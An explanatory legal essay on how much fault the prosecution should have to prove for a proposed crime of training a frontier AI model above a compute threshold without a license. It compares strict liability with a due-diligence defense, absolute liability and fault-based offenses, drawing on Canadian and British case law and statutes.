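# Strict Liability with a Due-Diligence Defense for Frontier AI Licensing Crimes

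## The crime, the levels of fault and who must prove what

A licensing crime is the offense of doing without a license something that is lawful only with one, such as driving a car, practicing medicine or selling liquor. Lawyers class most licensing crimes as regulatory offenses, or public welfare offenses, because they enforce standards for a lawful activity, whereas fraud and murder are wrong with or without a license. Courts and legislatures have argued since the nineteenth century over how much fault, if any, the prosecution should have to prove to convict someone of a regulatory offense.

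American legislators have lately proposed to bring the training of the most powerful AI models, usually called frontier models, under a licensing system of this kind. The example used from here on is a short hypothetical statute:

> No person may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a license. A person who does so commits an offense.

The text is silent about the developer's state of mind. How a legislature should fill that silence is the subject of everything that follows.

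No frontier AI licensing crime is in force in the United States. The nearest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which would require companies to get government authorization to develop advanced models and imprison individuals who recklessly broke the rules for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Neither the House nor the Senate version has become law, and a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported. Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but the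 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In the rest of the world, no country appears to have made it a crime to train a model above a set amount of computing without a licence, though this is harder to confirm. Some countries do require developers to register AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force* records one national law, apparently Vietnam's, that took effect on 1 March 2026 and classifies systems by their potential impact. But registering a high-risk system is different from needing permission to train a model.

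### What the threshold measures

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training, and a compute threshold is the number above which a legal duty begins.

The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. For scale, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never passed, would have required owners to report any data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its maximum, a data center of exactly that size would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the threshold. Real training uses only part of the theoretical maximum; at a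 third of it, reaching the threshold would take about five weeks.

Compute appeals to drafters of AI laws because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards without judging how capable or dangerous the model is. It is only a rough proxy for capability and danger, and drafters disagree about where to set the threshold. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill set it at 10^26 operations. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described uses the same number but adds a condition that the computing cost more than $100 million (amendments to the cost figures were then expected). The House version of the 2026 bill starts at 10^25.

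A compute threshold is awkward for criminal law because crossing it has no obvious effect. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations behaves much like one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. A driver can check for a license by looking in a wallet, but a developer can tell whether it has crossed the threshold only from its own measurements, which can be wrong.

### The prohibited act and the ladder of fault

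Criminal lawyers divide an offense into the prohibited act (actus reus) and the fault element (mens rea), which is the state of mind the prosecution must prove. In the model offense, the act has three parts: the accused trained the model, the training used more than 10^26 operations, and no license covered it. The prosecution must prove all three parts beyond reasonable doubt, however the legislature deals with fault.

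Fault itself comes in degrees, which form a ladder from the most blameworthy state of mind down to none at all.

| Level of fault | What it means for a developer that passes the threshold without a license |
|---|---|
| Intent | It sets out to train an unlicensed model of that size. |
| Knowledge | Its purpose may be something else, but it is aware that the training is passing the threshold. |
| Recklessness | It sees a real risk that the training will pass the threshold and carries on without good reason. |
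| Negligence | It does not see the risk, though a reasonable developer in its place would have. |
| No fault | It takes all reasonable care and passes the threshold anyway. |

Courts generally treat wilful blindness as seriously as knowledge. An engineer is wilfully blind if they suspect that the counter is wrong and leave the logs unopened to avoid finding out.

The most important distinction is between recklessness, where the developer was aware of the danger, and negligence, where it was not. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada said that negligence is not enough for a crime in the full sense, so someone who merely fails to make the inquiries a prudent person would make has not committed one. The same judgment gave Canadian law the two definitions needed here.

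Absolute liability means conviction on proof of the act alone, even if the accused shows that it was free of fault.

Strict liability, in the Canadian sense, means conviction on proof of the act unless the accused proves due diligence. The accused can do this by showing either that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent, or that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the prohibited event. Because the defense protects only careful developers, strict liability involves the same level of fault as negligence. It differs from an ordinary negligence offense in that the developer must prove it was careful, rather than the prosecution having to prove it was careless.

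Both branches concern facts. A developer that counts its operations correctly but misreads the statute and concludes that it needs no license has made a mistake of law, which is ordinarily no excuse. The line between mistakes of fact and mistakes of law can be fine. Kent Roach's *Absolute Liability Offences* describes a Canadian case in which a majority of the Supreme Court treated a driver's mistake about whether his license was suspended as a mistake of law, because the suspension followed automatically from other convictions.

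### One counting error under three versions of the offense

Suppose a company plans to stop training at 8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth below the threshold, and so does not apply for a license. It spreads the work over two data centers. The software that counts the operations misses some of those run at one center. The engineers stop when the screen shows 8 × 10^25, but the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26. Nobody at the company learns of the error until an inspector compares the records months later.

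If the legislature has written "knowingly" into the offense, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew its training had exceeded 10^26 operations. Every screen showed a lower number, so the company is acquitted. Because carelessness does not count as knowledge, this is true even if ten minutes of checking would have caught the mistake. Replacing "knowingly" with "recklessly" changes the result only if someone noticed a sign of the uncounted operations, saw what it might mean, and let the training continue.

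A knowledge requirement also protects some companies that deserve less sympathy. In a large organization, the person who sees the true figure may be far removed from the "directing minds", the people whose knowledge the law treats as the company's own. Roach gives the example of a fish company that had undersized lobsters on its premises, where it would have been difficult and perhaps impossible for the prosecution to prove that the directing minds knew about them, had that been required.

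Under absolute liability, the company is convicted once the prosecution proves the training, the total and the missing license. Even if the company bought the best software available and hired outsiders to test it, a judge can consider that only in sentencing. Supporters of absolute liability argue that the threat pushes organizations to take extra precautions. The objection, which seems stronger here, is that a developer already doing everything reasonable can do nothing more except stay well below the threshold. That would be an odd way to run a licensing system whose threshold is supposed to mark where the duty starts, though it might suit a legislature worried about frontier models.

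Under strict liability with a due-diligence defense, the verdict depends on how the error came about. If the company tested the software before the run and compared its totals every week with a separate estimate, but a hidden fault in a supplier's equipment corrupted both figures, it can probably show that it reasonably believed in a total that would have made the training lawful. The court would then acquit. If instead nobody had ever tested the software, and the finance department had bills for the second data center showing far more computing than the engineers' total allowed for, the court would convict because the company's belief, though just as honest, was unreasonable.

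A very similar case arose in Ontario. In *R. v. Hickey*, a speeding case from 1976 that the Supreme Court of Canada later recounted, a driver testified that he had trusted his speedometer, and a police officer's test at the scene showed that it was faulty. The Divisional Court classed speeding as a strict liability offense, accepted the driver's mistake as a defense and set the conviction aside. On the same facts, the Court of Appeal classed speeding as an absolute liability offense and restored the conviction. The Court of Appeal of Quebec has since heard another case involving a faulty speedometer, which also depended on the choice between strict and absolute liability.

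### Legal and evidential burdens

How convincing a developer's defense must be depends on which of two burdens the developer bears, both of which are called a burden of proof. A legal burden is the duty to persuade the court. When the accused bears it (a "reverse burden"), it must prove its defense on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. An evidential burden is lighter, because the accused need only point to enough evidence to make the defense a live issue. The prosecution must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

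One of the judges in *Hickey* explained how the rule for mistakes of fact depends on the offense. If the offense has a fault element such as knowledge, the accused's mistake need only be honest and leave the court with a reasonable doubt. In a strict liability offense, the mistake must also rest on reasonable grounds, and the accused must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Even when the offense requires knowledge, Lord Diplock explained in an English case that the Supreme Court of Canada quoted with approval, a jury may presume that the accused knew the facts until some evidence to the contrary comes from the accused, who alone can say what he believed and why.

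A legislature can attach either burden to a defense of reasonable care, and for some defendants the choice decides the case. In the example of the company with the faulty count, the chief engineer testifies that her team checked the software every week. The prosecution's expert testifies that the records of those checks look as if someone filled them in afterwards. The judge finds both witnesses believable and cannot say which account is more likely.

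If the company bears the legal burden, the judge must convict, because the company had to prove its defense was more likely than not and the evidence is evenly balanced. The judge must acquit if the company bears only an evidential burden. The engineer's testimony was enough to raise the issue, so the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had not taken care, and a judge who thinks the two accounts equally likely has a reasonable doubt.

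The difference between a legal and an evidential burden extends well beyond exact ties, which are rare. Suppose the judge thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the company took proper care. The company loses under a legal burden, but it should win under an evidential burden, because a one-in-three chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt on almost any view. (Courts avoid putting percentages on reasonable doubt, so the number is only an illustration.) The two rules give the same result when the judge thinks care was more likely than not or is sure there was none, and when the company has offered no evidence of care. In all other cases, the company is convicted only under the legal burden.

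A reverse legal burden allows a court to convict a developer even when the court thinks the developer may well have been careful. The usual justification is that the developer knows what precautions it took, while the prosecution often has no good way to find out. Canadian courts accept this trade-off and put the legal burden on the accused in strict liability cases.

### Three countries and one phrase

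The term "strict liability" causes the most confusion in this area because its meaning varies by country. In Canada, since 1978, it has meant liability with a due-diligence defense. British and American writers often use it for liability with no such defense, which Canadians call absolute liability. For example, an American study aid, Casebriefs' *Regina v. City of Sault Ste. Marie*, summarizes the Canadian judgment as creating a category between fault offenses and "strict liability" offenses, but the court gave the name "strict liability" to that middle category.

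British lawyers also call some offenses strict even though Parliament has written a due-diligence defense into the same statute. Canadian judges were not always consistent either. Before 1978, an Ontario appeal judge described strict liability as "sometimes referred to as absolute liability." With any unfamiliar offense, it is safer to check whether reasonable care is a defense and who has to prove it than to rely on the label. From here on, "strict liability" has the Canadian meaning.

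Strict liability in civil damages is a separate matter. An injured person sues for money and does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, as in a claim over a defective product. The case involves no prosecutor or conviction. A legislature could make AI developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were, and also enact a licensing crime with a due-diligence defense. A developer might then be acquitted of training without a license and still owe damages to someone the model harmed.

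## How Canada created the middle category

The Canadian meaning of strict liability comes from a case about household garbage. In November 1970, the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal and Construction to dispose of all its refuse. Cherokee had to provide the site, workers, materials and equipment. The site was beside Cannon Creek, which runs into the Root River, and contained freshwater springs that fed the creek. Cherokee covered the springs with fill and dumped garbage on top in layers, until the mound sloped steeply to within twenty feet of the creek. The dumping caused pollution, and a court convicted Cherokee under Ontario's water law.

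Prosecutors charged the city under the same section. It applied to any municipality or person that discharged material that might impair water quality, or that caused or permitted such a discharge. The penalty was a fine of up to $5,000 for a first conviction and, for a later one, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Like the model AI offense, the section had no words about the accused's state of mind.

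Four courts tried to fill that gap before the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The first judge acquitted the city because it had nothing to do with the dumping. The prosecution appealed, and a second judge retried the case and convicted the city. The Divisional Court quashed the conviction, mainly because it thought the charge combined several offenses, but also because it thought the prosecution had to prove fault. The Court of Appeal agreed about fault and ordered a new trial, although one dissenting judge thought the city must have known of the danger to the creek and had failed to use its powers of control. In 1978 a unanimous Supreme Court, in a judgment by Justice Brian Dickson, upheld the order for a new trial, but for a different reason.

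### Dickson's case against the two older categories

When a regulatory statute did not mention fault, courts had usually either required the prosecution to prove a guilty mind or held the accused guilty no matter how careful it had been. Dickson J. rejected both approaches to such statutes.

Dickson J. found no evidence that absolute liability makes people take more care, as its defenders claimed. They also warned that courts would be overwhelmed if prosecutors had to prove fault in every petty case. He replied that judges already hear evidence of care at sentencing, so they might as well hear it when deciding guilt. Traffic statutes in Alberta and Manitoba already allowed a judge to dismiss a charge if the driver had not been negligent.

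Defenders also said that the penalties were slight and carried little stigma. This was truer when fines were $20 or $25. The city faced fines of thousands of dollars, with prison possible on a second conviction, and Dickson J. thought that even an accused who received a small fine lost time, paid legal fees and suffered harm to their reputation.

His reply on deterrence is the weakest of these. He said that the assumptions behind absolute liability could not be established empirically, which does not show that they are false. His objection in principle, that the state should not punish people who did nothing wrong, doesn't depend on whether those assumptions are true.

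Dickson J. was just as firm that the prosecution should not have to prove intent or knowledge, because in most regulatory cases this would be virtually impossible. He drew on the earlier case about undersized lobsters, in which the judges adopted another court's warning that a regulatory statute requiring evil intent would be "nothing more than a legislative sieve." He also thought it mattered that the accused knows its own precautions better than the prosecution does, especially when the charge is pollution by "a large and complex corporation." An AI developer with several data centers and thousands of employees fits that description well.

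Other judges had already found a way between the extremes. In *Proudman v. Dayman*, a 1941 Australian case, the charge was permitting an unlicensed person to drive. Justice Dixon thought that even if the prosecution did not have to prove the accused knew the driver had no license, it did not follow that someone who honestly and reasonably believed the driver had one should be punished. In 1976 Canada's Law Reform Commission recommended a due-diligence defense for every offense outside the Criminal Code, with the burden of proof on the accused unless the offense specifically required intent or recklessness.

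Dickson J. argued that judges could make this change because judges had invented absolute liability for regulatory offenses, in nineteenth-century Britain, and judges in Canada, Australia and New Zealand had developed the defense. The English decision in *Woolmington* (1935) had held that an accused person never has to prove innocence, but he read it as a rule about true crimes. He found it ironic that lawyers would use a principle meant to protect the accused to deny the accused any defense. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, later opened this part of his reasoning to constitutional challenge.

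Dickson later became Chief Justice. When asked to name his favorite among his own cases, he chose this one, according to an article in the legal database vLex.

### Three categories and a presumption

The judgment replaced the two categories with three.

| Category | What the prosecution proves | What can save the accused | Which offenses belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fault (mens rea) | The act, and intent, knowledge or recklessness | A reasonable doubt about either | True crimes, and regulatory offenses with words such as "wilfully," "with intent," "knowingly" or "intentionally" |
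| Strict liability | The act | Proof, on the balance of probabilities, of all reasonable care | Regulatory offenses, unless the legislature has indicated otherwise |
| Absolute liability | The act | A reasonable doubt about the act; freedom from fault is no defense | Offenses for which the legislature has made clear that guilt follows from the act alone |

The middle category is the default for regulatory offenses. A single word such as "knowingly" makes an offense require full fault. There is no equivalent list of words for absolute liability, so courts decide whether it applies by looking at the overall regulatory scheme, its subject matter, the importance of the penalty and the precision of the language.

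The water statute was a fair test of the presumption because earlier judges had disagreed for decades over whether "cause" and "permit" implied a guilty mind. Dickson J. took this disagreement as a sign that the words fitted the middle category better than either of the others. Even language that sounds severe may not displace the presumption. In a case about vehicle registration, the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the words "and without further notice" in the statute created absolute liability, and it treated the offense as one of strict liability.

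A Canadian court reading the two sentences of the model AI offense would therefore probably allow a defense of reasonable care, although the text does not mention one. But courts presume strict liability for regulatory offenses, while for true crimes they presume that the prosecution must prove full fault. Dickson J. could easily treat the water offense as regulatory because the statute was provincial, and a Canadian province has no power to create a true crime. That reasoning would not apply to a national AI statute. If the statute threatened decades in prison, defense lawyers could argue that unlicensed training was a true crime and that the prosecution had to prove at least recklessness. A legislature that wants the middle category would do better to write the defense into the statute.

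### Mistakes of fact and reasonable steps

The defense has two branches because it grew out of cases about mistakes. Many of the older charges concerned what Dickson J. called an unlawful status, such as driving without a valid license or owning property in a dangerous condition. In these cases, carelessness means failing to find out the relevant facts. In other cases the accused knows those facts, and the issue is whether it did enough to prevent what happened. Dickson J. saw no reason to accept a defense of care in the first situation and refuse it in the second.

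In an AI case, the mistake branch could cover more than counting errors. For example, a developer with a suspended license might train a model because a clerical error left the license listed as active in the official register.

The reasonable-steps branch suits a developer that knows how much compute it has used and whether it has a license. For example, a developer might be waiting for a license while a training run is due to pass 10^26 operations within days. It sets an automatic stop at 9.5 × 10^25, tests the stop, and has an engineer on call. The stop then fails overnight because of a hidden defect in a supplier's update, and the run passes the threshold before the engineer can halt it. The developer would ask the court to acquit because it took all reasonable steps to avoid passing the threshold.

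Those steps must aim at avoiding "the particular event," in Dickson J.'s words. For unlicensed training, the event is training past the threshold without a license. A developer's excellent cybersecurity and months of safety testing would not support the defense unless they helped prevent that event.

The court repeated in 2013 that the standard for both branches of the defense is objective (quoted in *Due Diligence in Supreme Court of Canada*, 2013).

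### Contractors, employees and directing minds

Sault Ste. Marie had paid another company to handle its garbage, and the first judge thought the city was therefore not responsible for the pollution. Dickson J. disagreed. He held that responsibility depends on whether the accused can and should control the activity at the point where the pollution occurs, not on whether the other company is called an independent contractor. If the contract gives the accused a right to step in, and doing so could have prevented the harm, the accused will usually be responsible.

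Dickson J. said a homeowner who pays a collection service is probably not guilty if the collector dumps the garbage into a river, but a large corporation that hires a small, inexperienced local firm to dispose of industrial pollutants is probably in a very different position. A city has legislative powers that private customers lack, and he said it could not "slough off responsibility by contracting out the work."

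An AI developer that rents its computing from a cloud company would be much more like the large corporation than the homeowner, because it decides how long the training runs and can stop it at any time. It could still argue that it took reasonable care by relying on the cloud company's meters, but it would have to prove this.

A rule based on control could discourage clients from supervising their contractors, since supervision shows control and control brings responsibility. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in a later case about roadworks in Greater Sudbury, another Ontario city. As Mondaq's *The Belt and Braces Approach* recounts, an employee of the city's contractor, Interpaving, struck and killed a pedestrian while backing up a road grader. Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the city could count as an employer under the safety statute, and sent the question of due diligence back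 to a lower court. On the city's further appeal, the judges whose view prevailed said that sending inspectors to the site did not condemn the city and might well help it prove due diligence, according to *City breached its duties as employer, Supreme Court rules*. They also considered it relevant whether the city had screened the contractor before hiring it. A developer that audits its cloud supplier's meters should likewise be able to use those audits to help prove due diligence.

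When a company is charged, the court must decide whose carelessness counts as the company's own. In a civil suit, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Dickson J. refused to apply that rule because the city was on trial for an offense and the care in question had to be its own. When an employee commits the prohibited act, the court asks whether the employer directed or approved it, and whether the employer set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. For a corporation, the people who must have taken this care are its "directing mind and will."

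So a company can keep its defense even if one engineer is careless. Suppose an engineer restarts a halted run without the required approval and continues it past the threshold. If the company's leaders had installed a control on restarts, trained staff to use it and regularly checked that they did, the court could acquit the company. If the leaders had approved a written policy but never asked whether anyone followed it, the company would have a proper system only on paper and would fail the second half of the test.

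The directing-mind rule thus helps large companies under strict liability, as it does when the prosecution has to prove knowledge. But its leaders' ignorance is no longer enough to acquit a company, because the company has to present evidence of what they did.

Sault Ste. Marie had brought no evidence that it had taken care, because nobody had told it that care was a defense. The trial judge had not considered the point either. Dickson J. ordered a new trial because he thought it unfair to decide whether the city had been at fault using findings that judges had made for other purposes.

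### Waiting for a renewal notice

Two later cases tested the due-diligence defense on licenses. In the first, *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada decided two joined prosecutions under Quebec's Highway Safety Code. It convicted both defendants, whom a municipal court had acquitted.

Louis Tétreault drove without a valid license. He said he had expected a renewal notice and had confused the license's expiry date with the due date of the fee to keep it. He did not show that he had done anything to check. The Supreme Court held that the lower courts had mistaken passivity for diligence. Diligence requires active steps to learn one's obligations, so passive ignorance is no defense.

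The other defendant, a numbered company, had a more sympathetic case. When its representative registered a vehicle, an employee of the provincial automobile agency told him that a renewal notice would arrive about 60 days before the registration expired on March 31, 2002. The agency mailed the notice in January but left out the apartment number, which it had on file. The post office returned the envelope, and in April the police stopped the vehicle. The agency had clearly made a mistake, but the company still lost because it had done nothing when the notice failed to arrive, even though a phone call in February would probably have uncovered the problem.

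The company also raised the defense of officially induced error, which excuses some people who break the law on an official's bad advice. The court confirmed that the defense has six elements:

- the accused made an error of law, or of mixed law and fact;
- it considered the legal consequences of what it was about to do;
- it got advice from an appropriate official;
- the advice was reasonable;
- the advice was wrong;
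- the accused relied on it.

The company failed on the second and the last. The agency's employee had described how the office sent out notices, but nobody had asked what the law required of an owner who never received one.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its license expires on June 30, the reminder goes to an employee who left in the spring, and the training continues into July. The company could begin to show due diligence with evidence that it kept its own calendar of license dates and that someone checked it before each run. Evidence that the agency had always sent reminders would help little. A developer would also be in Tétreault's position if the agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and the developer had not looked at the regulations since its last model.

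### A careful reading that was wrong

In the second case, *La Souveraine, Compagnie d'assurance générale v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013), the insurer had considered its legal position and explained it to the regulator. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this did not establish due diligence.

La Souveraine, an Alberta insurer, was authorized to sell insurance in Quebec, but its Winnipeg broker, Flanders, was not. In 2004 Flanders arranged a master policy for GE, a finance company, covering recreational vehicles GE had financed at dealerships across Canada. Fifty-six of the dealerships that joined were in Quebec. After a competitor complained, the Quebec regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), asked La Souveraine for information.

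La Souveraine replied in writing in June 2005 that it saw no licensing problem. GE had its head office in Ontario, where the parties had negotiated the policy, and GE paid the premiums directly to Flanders. The AMF did not respond, and in August Flanders invited the Quebec dealers to renew. The AMF next contacted La Souveraine in January 2006, when it laid 56 charges, one for each dealership. In each, it alleged that La Souveraine had consented to or authorized a policy issued by an unregistered firm.

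La Souveraine knew all the relevant facts, including that the vehicles were in Quebec and that Flanders was not registered there. Its only mistake was believing that Quebec law did not require registration. Six of the nine judges held that this was purely a mistake of law, so due diligence was unavailable. Even a reasonable mistake of law is no defense to a strict liability offense unless an official induced it. The majority reasoned that regulatory offenses exist to protect the public, and that a general excuse for reasonable misreadings of the law would weaken that protection.

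vLex's *Regulatory Offences* presents the decision as less final, describing the court as open to a new defense based on the complexity of regulation but content to leave that debate for later. The official summary of the majority's reasons is much firmer, so a developer would be unwise to rely on that reading.

An AI developer's case could depend on whether its mistake was one of fact or of law. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then continues training it six months later with another 4 × 10^25. Its lawyers advise that each stage counts separately under the statute. If a court decides that the stages must be added together, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has committed the offense, even though its meters were accurate. Another company that understood the statute but relied on a well-tested meter with a hidden fault could be acquitted on the same total.

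A defense for reasonable legal mistakes would reward developers for collecting favorable legal opinions, and the companies most able to pay for them are the ones the statute targets. Refusing that defense seems harsh when a statute is new and no court has interpreted it, but Canadian law leaves developers a safer course. They can ask the licensing agency the precise question, get an answer from an official with authority to give it, and follow that answer.

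The weakness of that course is that the agency may not reply. Justice Abella dissented in *La Souveraine* on this point. She saw no principled reason to limit officially induced error to cases where an official had spoken. If a reasonable person in the accused's place would have expected a timely correction, she argued, silence could amount to approval, and the regulator should share the blame. She would have stopped the prosecution. The majority upheld all 56 convictions. According to vLex's *Supreme Court Considers Defences Available To Regulatory Offences*, the fine came to $560,000, or $10,000 a count. Justices LeBel and Fish would have entered a single conviction. On the majority's approach, a developer that writes to the agency and hears nothing for seven months should not treat the silence as permission to start training.

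## How British statutes write the defense

When a British statute says nothing about fault, a court either requires the prosecution to prove a guilty mind or convicts on the act alone. British courts never adopted the middle category that Dickson J. created in Canada, so a defendant's care is a defense only if Parliament has written that defense into the statute.

In *Sweet v. Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that when a statute does not mention fault, courts should start by presuming that Parliament meant the prosecution to prove it. The defendant was a teacher who had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis, and the Lords quashed the conviction.

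*Gammon v. Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984) explained when courts may set the presumption aside. After part of a temporary structure collapsed on a building site, prosecutors charged the builders with materially departing from the approved plans. The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from British territories, held that the builders could be guilty without knowing that the departure was material. A court may set the presumption aside only if the statute does so clearly or by necessary implication, the subject is one of social concern such as public safety, and liability without fault would encourage people to be more careful. The presumption is strongest for "truly criminal" offenses, but a court can sometimes set it aside even when the offense carries a prison term, which in this case was up to three years.

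Under these rules, a court could read the two-sentence AI offense as imposing strict liability or as requiring proof of a guilty mind. A prosecutor would stress public safety to argue for strict liability, and the developer would stress the penalty and the stigma to argue against it. Under either reading, the verdict would not depend on how carefully the developer had counted its operations.

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords' leading case on due diligence, Lord Reid regretted that the law had nothing between strict liability and requiring the prosecution to prove a guilty mind. He thought it would have been just to presume fault once the prosecution had proved the facts, and to let the accused prove that he was blameless. Dickson J. did something close to this seven years later. But Lord Reid said that British courts "could not, or thought they could not,"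 do it, because the prosecution always had to prove a guilty mind when an offense required one. Parliament could have passed a general defense, but had dealt with the problem "piecemeal," offense by offense.

### The general defense that Parliament never passed

In *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (August 2010), the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, proposed giving courts a general power to apply a due-diligence defense to statutory offenses that did not require proof of fault. The accused would have had to prove the defense.

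This would have covered hundreds of old offenses without Parliament having to amend each one. It would also have been less predictable than the Canadian rule, under which courts presume that the defense applies to a regulatory offense. A company in England might not have known until its trial whether the judge would use the power.

Parliament has not enacted the proposed general due-diligence defense. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*, the government adopted some of the paper's other ideas in guidance to departments on when to create offenses. The Commission put the proposals on corporate liability on hold for a fuller project. The government asked for a project on corporate crime in November 2020, but that work centered on how to attribute crimes to companies. Parliament has used some of the ideas from that later project.

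### The wording of the defenses

Parliament has instead written many separate defenses, and their wording varies. Under each statute below, the accused bears the legal burden of proving the defense, though human-rights law can sometimes reduce such a burden to an evidential one.

| Statute | What makes the accused liable | What the accused must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Descriptions Act 1968, section 24 | A false description or price | The offense was due to a mistake, reliance on information, another person's act or default, an accident or another cause beyond its control; and it took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" |
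| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 40 | Failure to meet a safety duty "so far as is reasonably practicable" | It was not reasonably practicable to do more |
| Food Safety Act 1990, section 21 | Unsafe or misdescribed food | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence |
| Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Bribery by a person associated with the organization, to win it business or an advantage | It had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery |
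| Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | An associated person's help with tax evasion | It had reasonable prevention procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |
| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 | Fraud by an associated person, intended to benefit the organization or its clients | The same as in the 2017 Act |

The 1968 defense has two parts: the cause of the offense and the care the company took to prevent it. A company that blames someone else must normally name that person, as far as it can, in a notice to the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. To show care, the company must have set up a system to prevent offenses and made sure it worked. The word "all" does not require every conceivable precaution. Lord Diplock, another of the judges in *Tesco*, said that what a court can reasonably expect depends on the gravity of the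 harm, the nature of the business, cost and practicability.

Under the Food Safety Act, a defendant must prove that it took care but need not prove what caused the offense. A similar rule would help a developer whose meters had undercounted for reasons nobody could discover. The Act also has an easier defense for some sellers who neither prepared nor imported the food. They can use it by proving that an outsider was to blame, that they made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on their supplier's checks, and that they neither knew of the problem nor had reason to suspect it. A similar clause in an AI statute could cover a developer that relied on a cloud company's compute figures.

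Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), courts have read "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer can be guilty even if nobody is hurt. An AI offense on this model could punish a developer for running a large training program without proper controls, even if no run ever passed 10^26 operations.

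Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, argues that this approach suits fields where an expert regulator can advise companies and warn them before anything goes wrong. An AI licensing agency could be such a regulator. He thinks offenses triggered by an actual crime suit fields where prosecutors only react to wrongdoing.

"Adequate" in the Bribery Act looks harder to satisfy than "reasonable," since procedures that failed to stop a bribe were in one sense inadequate. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 concluded that the word should mean nothing stricter than reasonable in all the circumstances. Horder still sees a difference. A company that has just bought another business might reasonably need time to improve its new subsidiary's weak procedures, so for a while its procedures could be reasonable without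 being adequate. Unlike the Bribery Act, the 2017 and 2023 Acts also give a defense to an organization that reasonably had no procedures at all.

### Tesco and the washing powder

*Tesco v. Nattrass*, a case about the price of washing powder, tested the 1968 wording. In September 1969, a poster in the window of Tesco's supermarket in Northwich, Cheshire, advertised Radiant washing powder at the reduced price of 2s. 11d. (two shillings and eleven pence). When the specially marked packets ran out, an assistant, Miss Rogers, filled the shelf with ordinary packets at the normal price of 3s. 11d. and did not tell the store manager, John Clement.

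The next morning a pensioner, Thomas Coane, looked for a packet at the advertised price, had to pay full price, and complained to an inspector. Clement was supposed to check the special offers every day. He had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book that morning without checking the shelf, and he thought four empty cases in the stockroom were full. He wrote the same entry for earlier days that week only after the complaint. If he had known the truth, he would have removed the poster or sold the ordinary packets at the lower price.

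The prosecutor charged Tesco, and Tesco blamed Clement. Tesco showed that it had chosen him carefully, sent him on a six-day management course and given him a half-day's training on the 1968 Act. A branch inspector, who supervised only six to eight stores, visited every week. An area controller, a regional director and the board ranked above the inspector. Tesco had also issued a manual and several notices on complying with the Act.

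The magistrates accepted that Tesco had exercised all due diligence, but they convicted it and fined it £25. In their view, Clement had represented the company when he supervised the staff, so he could not be "another person." On appeal, the Divisional Court held that he was another person but upheld the conviction because it thought Tesco had delegated its duty of care to him, which made his carelessness Tesco's own.

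The House of Lords rejected both arguments and acquitted Tesco. Viscount Dilhorne pointed out that if one man had owned all of Tesco's shops, about eight hundred of them, Clement would obviously have been another person, and he saw no reason to think Parliament wanted a different answer for a company. The judges treated only the board, the managing director, perhaps other superior officers, and anyone to whom the board had given full discretion over part of the business as the company itself. Clement took orders from three levels of supervisors below the board. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine," and Tesco had kept the duty of designing and supervising the system he worked in.

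Many people disliked the result. Hansard (1971) records that members of Parliament questioned the government about it six weeks later. Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained that nobody had expected a large company "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers." J. T. Price worried that the main culprits in factory safety cases might escape if prosecutors took the same approach and went after the worker on the spot. The minister, Nicholas Ridley, replied that prosecutors should charge the person who was guilty, "not ... anyone handy."

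Critics object that the rule rewards delegation. A shopkeeper who forgets to take down his own poster has failed to take care and has no defense, while a chain with hundreds of shops can be acquitted after the same lapse because it has put several layers of staff between the board and the poster. Lord Reid denied that this favored large companies, because Clement could be prosecuted just as the shopkeeper could. That treats the two men equally, but the company that ran the promotion still pays no fine.

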